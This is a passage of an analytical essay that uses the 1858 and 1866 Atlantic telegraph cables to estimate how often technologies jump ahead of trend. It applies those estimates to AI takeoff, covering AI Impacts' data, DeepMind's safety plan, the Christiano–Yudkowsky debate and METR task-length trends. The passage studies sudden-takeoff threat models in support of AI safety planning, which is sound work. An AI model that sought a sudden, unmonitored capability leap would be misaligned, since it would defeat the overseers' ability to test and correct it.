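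A simple before-and-after comparison could have picked up the effects of other changes, particularly as the American Civil War had ended only months before the data begin. Steinwender accounted for transport costs and cotton supplies, and the drop in the price gap remained. Prices in the two cities also drifted further apart when news was delayed, whether by storms that held up the steamers before the cable or by breakdowns of the line after it. These results make it hard to attribute the change to anything except the speed of news.

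*The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows* (Hoag 2006) looks at a single security that traded in both New York and London. The lag between its two prices appears to have dropped from ten days to zero. One security is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the cotton data.

Steinwender estimates the benefit to the cotton trade at about 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports, which is a large gain from a single invention but far less than a thousand years of growth. Neither study covers prices far enough back to express the change as a discontinuity in years. The 1858 cable, which produced the larger of AI Impacts' two jumps, brought no comparable benefit because it was too slow for commercial use. Traders had to wait for the 1866 cable, whose measured jump was 750 years smaller.

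## What the case says about the chance of a sudden jump in AI

The two telegraph cables are among ten events that, in Grace's judgment, put some metric at least a century ahead of a well-established trend. The others range from the Pyramid of Djoser, built in about 2650 BC, to a superconductor discovered in 1987. AI Impacts found the ten by examining 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The rate of large jumps this implies depends on which total the ten events are divided by.

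### Four rates from the same data

| Large, robust jumps as a share of | Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Trends | 32% | Did this trend jump at least once in the period studied? |
| Years in a trend | 0.1% | Will it jump this year? |
| New data points | 1.4% | Will the next data point be a jump? |
| Total progress | 14% | Will progress pass a given level in a jump? |

The figures differ because a jump takes little time but accounts for a large share of the total progress. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 100 over 500 years and gains 40 of those points in a single year. The chance of a jump in any one year is 0.2 percent. But a level picked at random between 0 and 100 has a 40 percent chance of being one that the metric passed during the jump.

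The 14 percent figure is the most relevant of the four to the dispute about takeoff. People who expect a leap usually have a particular level in mind, such as that of a human researcher, and want to know whether AI will pass it suddenly. The yearly figure also depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged those rates, so a trend with a century of data counts as much as one with five thousand years. Pooling the years from every trend instead gives about 0.02 percent, because a few very long, thinly documented histories account for most of the years.

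### How the choice of cases affects the rates

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make the figures too low. Choosing trends that seemed likely to jump probably biases the figures much more.

The ten events are not independent either. Four of them (the two cables, the 1919 flight and the 1957 missile) set records for crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts tracked passengers, messages and military payloads separately, but the same ships had carried all three for centuries. Treating the three as one trend would lower the 32 percent only to 28 percent. But only two of the 38 trends had more than one large, robust jump, and both were Atlantic trends. The project therefore provides little evidence on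 whether one such jump makes another more likely.

More evidence links a jump to a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a discontinuity of some size. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. Part of it is arithmetic, since the first record on a much steeper trend will often be well ahead of the old trend. Still, anyone who sees a jump in AI should probably prepare for faster progress afterwards, rather than wait for the old trend to catch up.

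Two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose quite smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of trend. That trend covered just two years, so it was a poor basis for comparison.

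### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that others had compiled for another purpose. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. Nineteen had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Sempere rated 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

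Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust discontinuity, which leaves four in 50, rounded to about 10 percent. Among the technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, the first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. This suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general. The second figure matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck.

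For AI, Sempere raised the 10 percent to 30 percent, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. Sempere said the adjustment drew on forecasting experience, not a principled method, and might change substantially with more thought. Critics of the GPT-3 example argued that OpenAI had used more computing power and got roughly the improvement expected from the existing trend.

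A researcher at AI Impacts found the unadjusted estimate reasonable but possibly too high. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, close to Sempere's guess of a third. But some entries, such as robotics, are whole fields, and a field has more chances to jump than a single technology. The researcher added that AI might also count as a field, but then many of its jumps would hardly matter. A leap in diagnosing cancer, for example, seems much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. Sempere split the list to check whether broad entries jumped more often, and found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad entries and 24 percent of the narrow ones. With only 50 entries, this is weak evidence against the researcher's point about fields.

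Sempere's 10 percent figure also covers a jump at any point in a technology's history. A jump at about the time AI reaches human ability is a narrower event, so it should have a lower starting probability.

Another critic thought the whole approach mistaken, because with enough work in the archives someone can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups it affected, as European shipbuilding was for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the list did not explain jumps away like this. Sempere still counted radar as a big jump, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War. This is a fair defence of the list, but the critic was right that a gradual change can still be sudden for the people it affects. Undersea cables grew longer for years before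 one crossed the Atlantic, but this gave warning only to people who were following cable lengths.

### DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the AI company Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI here means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The plan relies on AI progress being fairly free of large jumps. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can test their safety methods on one generation and correct them before the next.

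Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could multiply very quickly, and capabilities with it. Capabilities might then seem to make a huge jump in a short time, but Shah and colleagues would still call the progress continuous because the inputs had jumped too.

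They argue that heavy investment smooths progress. When thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one of these has a limited effect overall, either because the unsolved problems still limit progress or because it is one contribution among many. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first.

Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' collection, and its conclusion that the base rate is low, as evidence that large jumps are rare in such fields. That conclusion appears to come from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which predates the project's main results. Grace introduced that article in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) as a set of reasons to expect a jump, hoping to help a debate in which few people seemed to change their minds. AI Impacts had then verified only about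 five discontinuities and had not finished investigating.

By spring 2020 the list had ten large, robust events, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than expected, though still not that common. Grace had earlier inferred that there were few because good examples were hard to find. People then suggested better examples, and jumps turned up in trends where nobody was particularly looking for them. When AI Impacts last updated its 2018 page in May 2020, after Grace's remark, it still called the base rate "extremely low". The later totals are a better guide, and they support only the weaker claim that such jumps are uncommon.

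Some of the later data favour DeepMind's argument. AI Impacts found that jumps were rarer in metrics closer to what people wanted, meaning how well a product does its job, than in metrics that track one feature, such as a ship's size. The 16 feature metrics averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six performance metrics averaged 0.3, and none of those was large. But DeepMind's argument requires that more effort to improve a metric makes jumps less likely, and Grace left that question open. The telegraph fits the argument poorly, because so much effort went into both cables.

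The 1858 cable still looks abrupt even when progress is measured against inputs. After the failures in June, one more attempt with much the same equipment produced a 32-fold gain in speed. Progress can be abrupt relative to inputs whenever it depends on passing a threshold.

Shah and colleagues consider thresholds the most convincing argument for a future jump. For example, AI might need a certain level of coherent reasoning before many other abilities appear together. They reply that other fields also have thresholds, yet rarely see large jumps. The strength of this reply depends on how well we know the rate of large jumps in those fields.

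Their evidence from AI does not have this weakness. Average scores across many tasks have tended to rise predictably with computing power, even when scores on single tasks have not. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step, and the two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes more cautiously that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but that the evidence is too limited to rule them out.

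### Whether value jumps too

A technical jump may matter little if it doesn't come with a jump in something people care about. But according to the payoff-threshold argument, steady technical progress might produce a sudden jump in economic value or military power, just as a gradually improving boat becomes far more useful once it can reach the next island.

AI Impacts uses an example about guns to show how a technology's performance can jump without a jump in its value for money. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires slightly slower. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The speed of guns may jump, but the faster gun costs so much more that its value for money does not. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive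 energy for their weight but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

AI Impacts describes this reply as theoretical and is unsure how well the evidence supports it. The reply also holds only if people foresee the threshold and can raise the money to reach it. Raising the money took Field years after 1858.

One version of the argument, specific to AI, is that people do most of the world's work, so AI slightly better than people might be worth vastly more than AI slightly worse. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that AI will be better at some tasks than others, so it should overtake people at many different times. This would spread out the gains unless one ability, such as AI research, matters much more than the rest.

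### Crowded fields and unusual prototypes

Christiano debated these questions in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of a very fast takeoff. Christiano argued that a crowded, well-funded field leaves few easy gains, and that a leap is more likely when a large laboratory enters an area previously left to individual programmers. He explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, this way. He expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before it could transform the world. He also argued that if a system could improve itself drastically in a day, an earlier one should have been able to do it in a month.

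Yudkowsky agreed that the decisive AI would have precursors but denied that they would have similar effects. His examples were of small differences with large effects. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. He also argued that the decisive AI might be a strange prototype unlike the systems that companies were selling. There might be no warning in the economy, because regulation and slow adoption could keep earlier AI from having much effect on it.

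Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make AI useful at every step. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a fairly small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion, questioned how useful history could be, because a record of boat and building sizes would not have helped anyone in 1800 predict the power of a bomb based on unknown physics. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, preferred to start from a historical rate, about 5 percent in the discussion, and adjust it only for a specific reason. Shah would have accepted new physics as a reason but saw nothing comparable in AI. The disagreement is largely about whether general intelligence will be something new, as nuclear fission was, or a scaled-up version of existing AI.

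Christiano and Yudkowsky had little success finding a bet that would separate their views. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing distinctive beforehand. If that is right, years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, and he can claim little credit for surprises along the way.

### What ten years of progress would mean for AI now

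A sudden jump in AI would have to exceed the recent trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, before subtracting the time since the previous record. A ten-year discontinuity at that rate would require a gain of at least 140 points.

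METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

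Ten years at that pace is about 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold increase. Starting from 27 hours, a model ten years ahead of trend could do tasks that would take a person more than 100 million years of full-time work. Much smaller jumps would also be alarming. If the next model could complete a task that takes a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, the jump would be roughly six doublings, or a discontinuity of less than two years. A jump to tasks that take 40 working years would be a discontinuity of about three and a half years.

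The 1858 cable brought a 32-fold improvement, which would have taken about 205 years on the exponential trend for steamships. An improvement of that size would take 18 months on METR's AI trend.

AI Impacts' statistics are poor evidence about the jumps that matter most for AI, because they include only discontinuities of ten years or more. Grace left the distribution of smaller steps for later work. The 2007 jump in chess was too small to be included, but a five-year jump on METR's trend would be nearly 17 doublings. The warning threshold proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is on a more useful scale. A model that just met it would represent 15 months of progress in three months, a discontinuity of one year.
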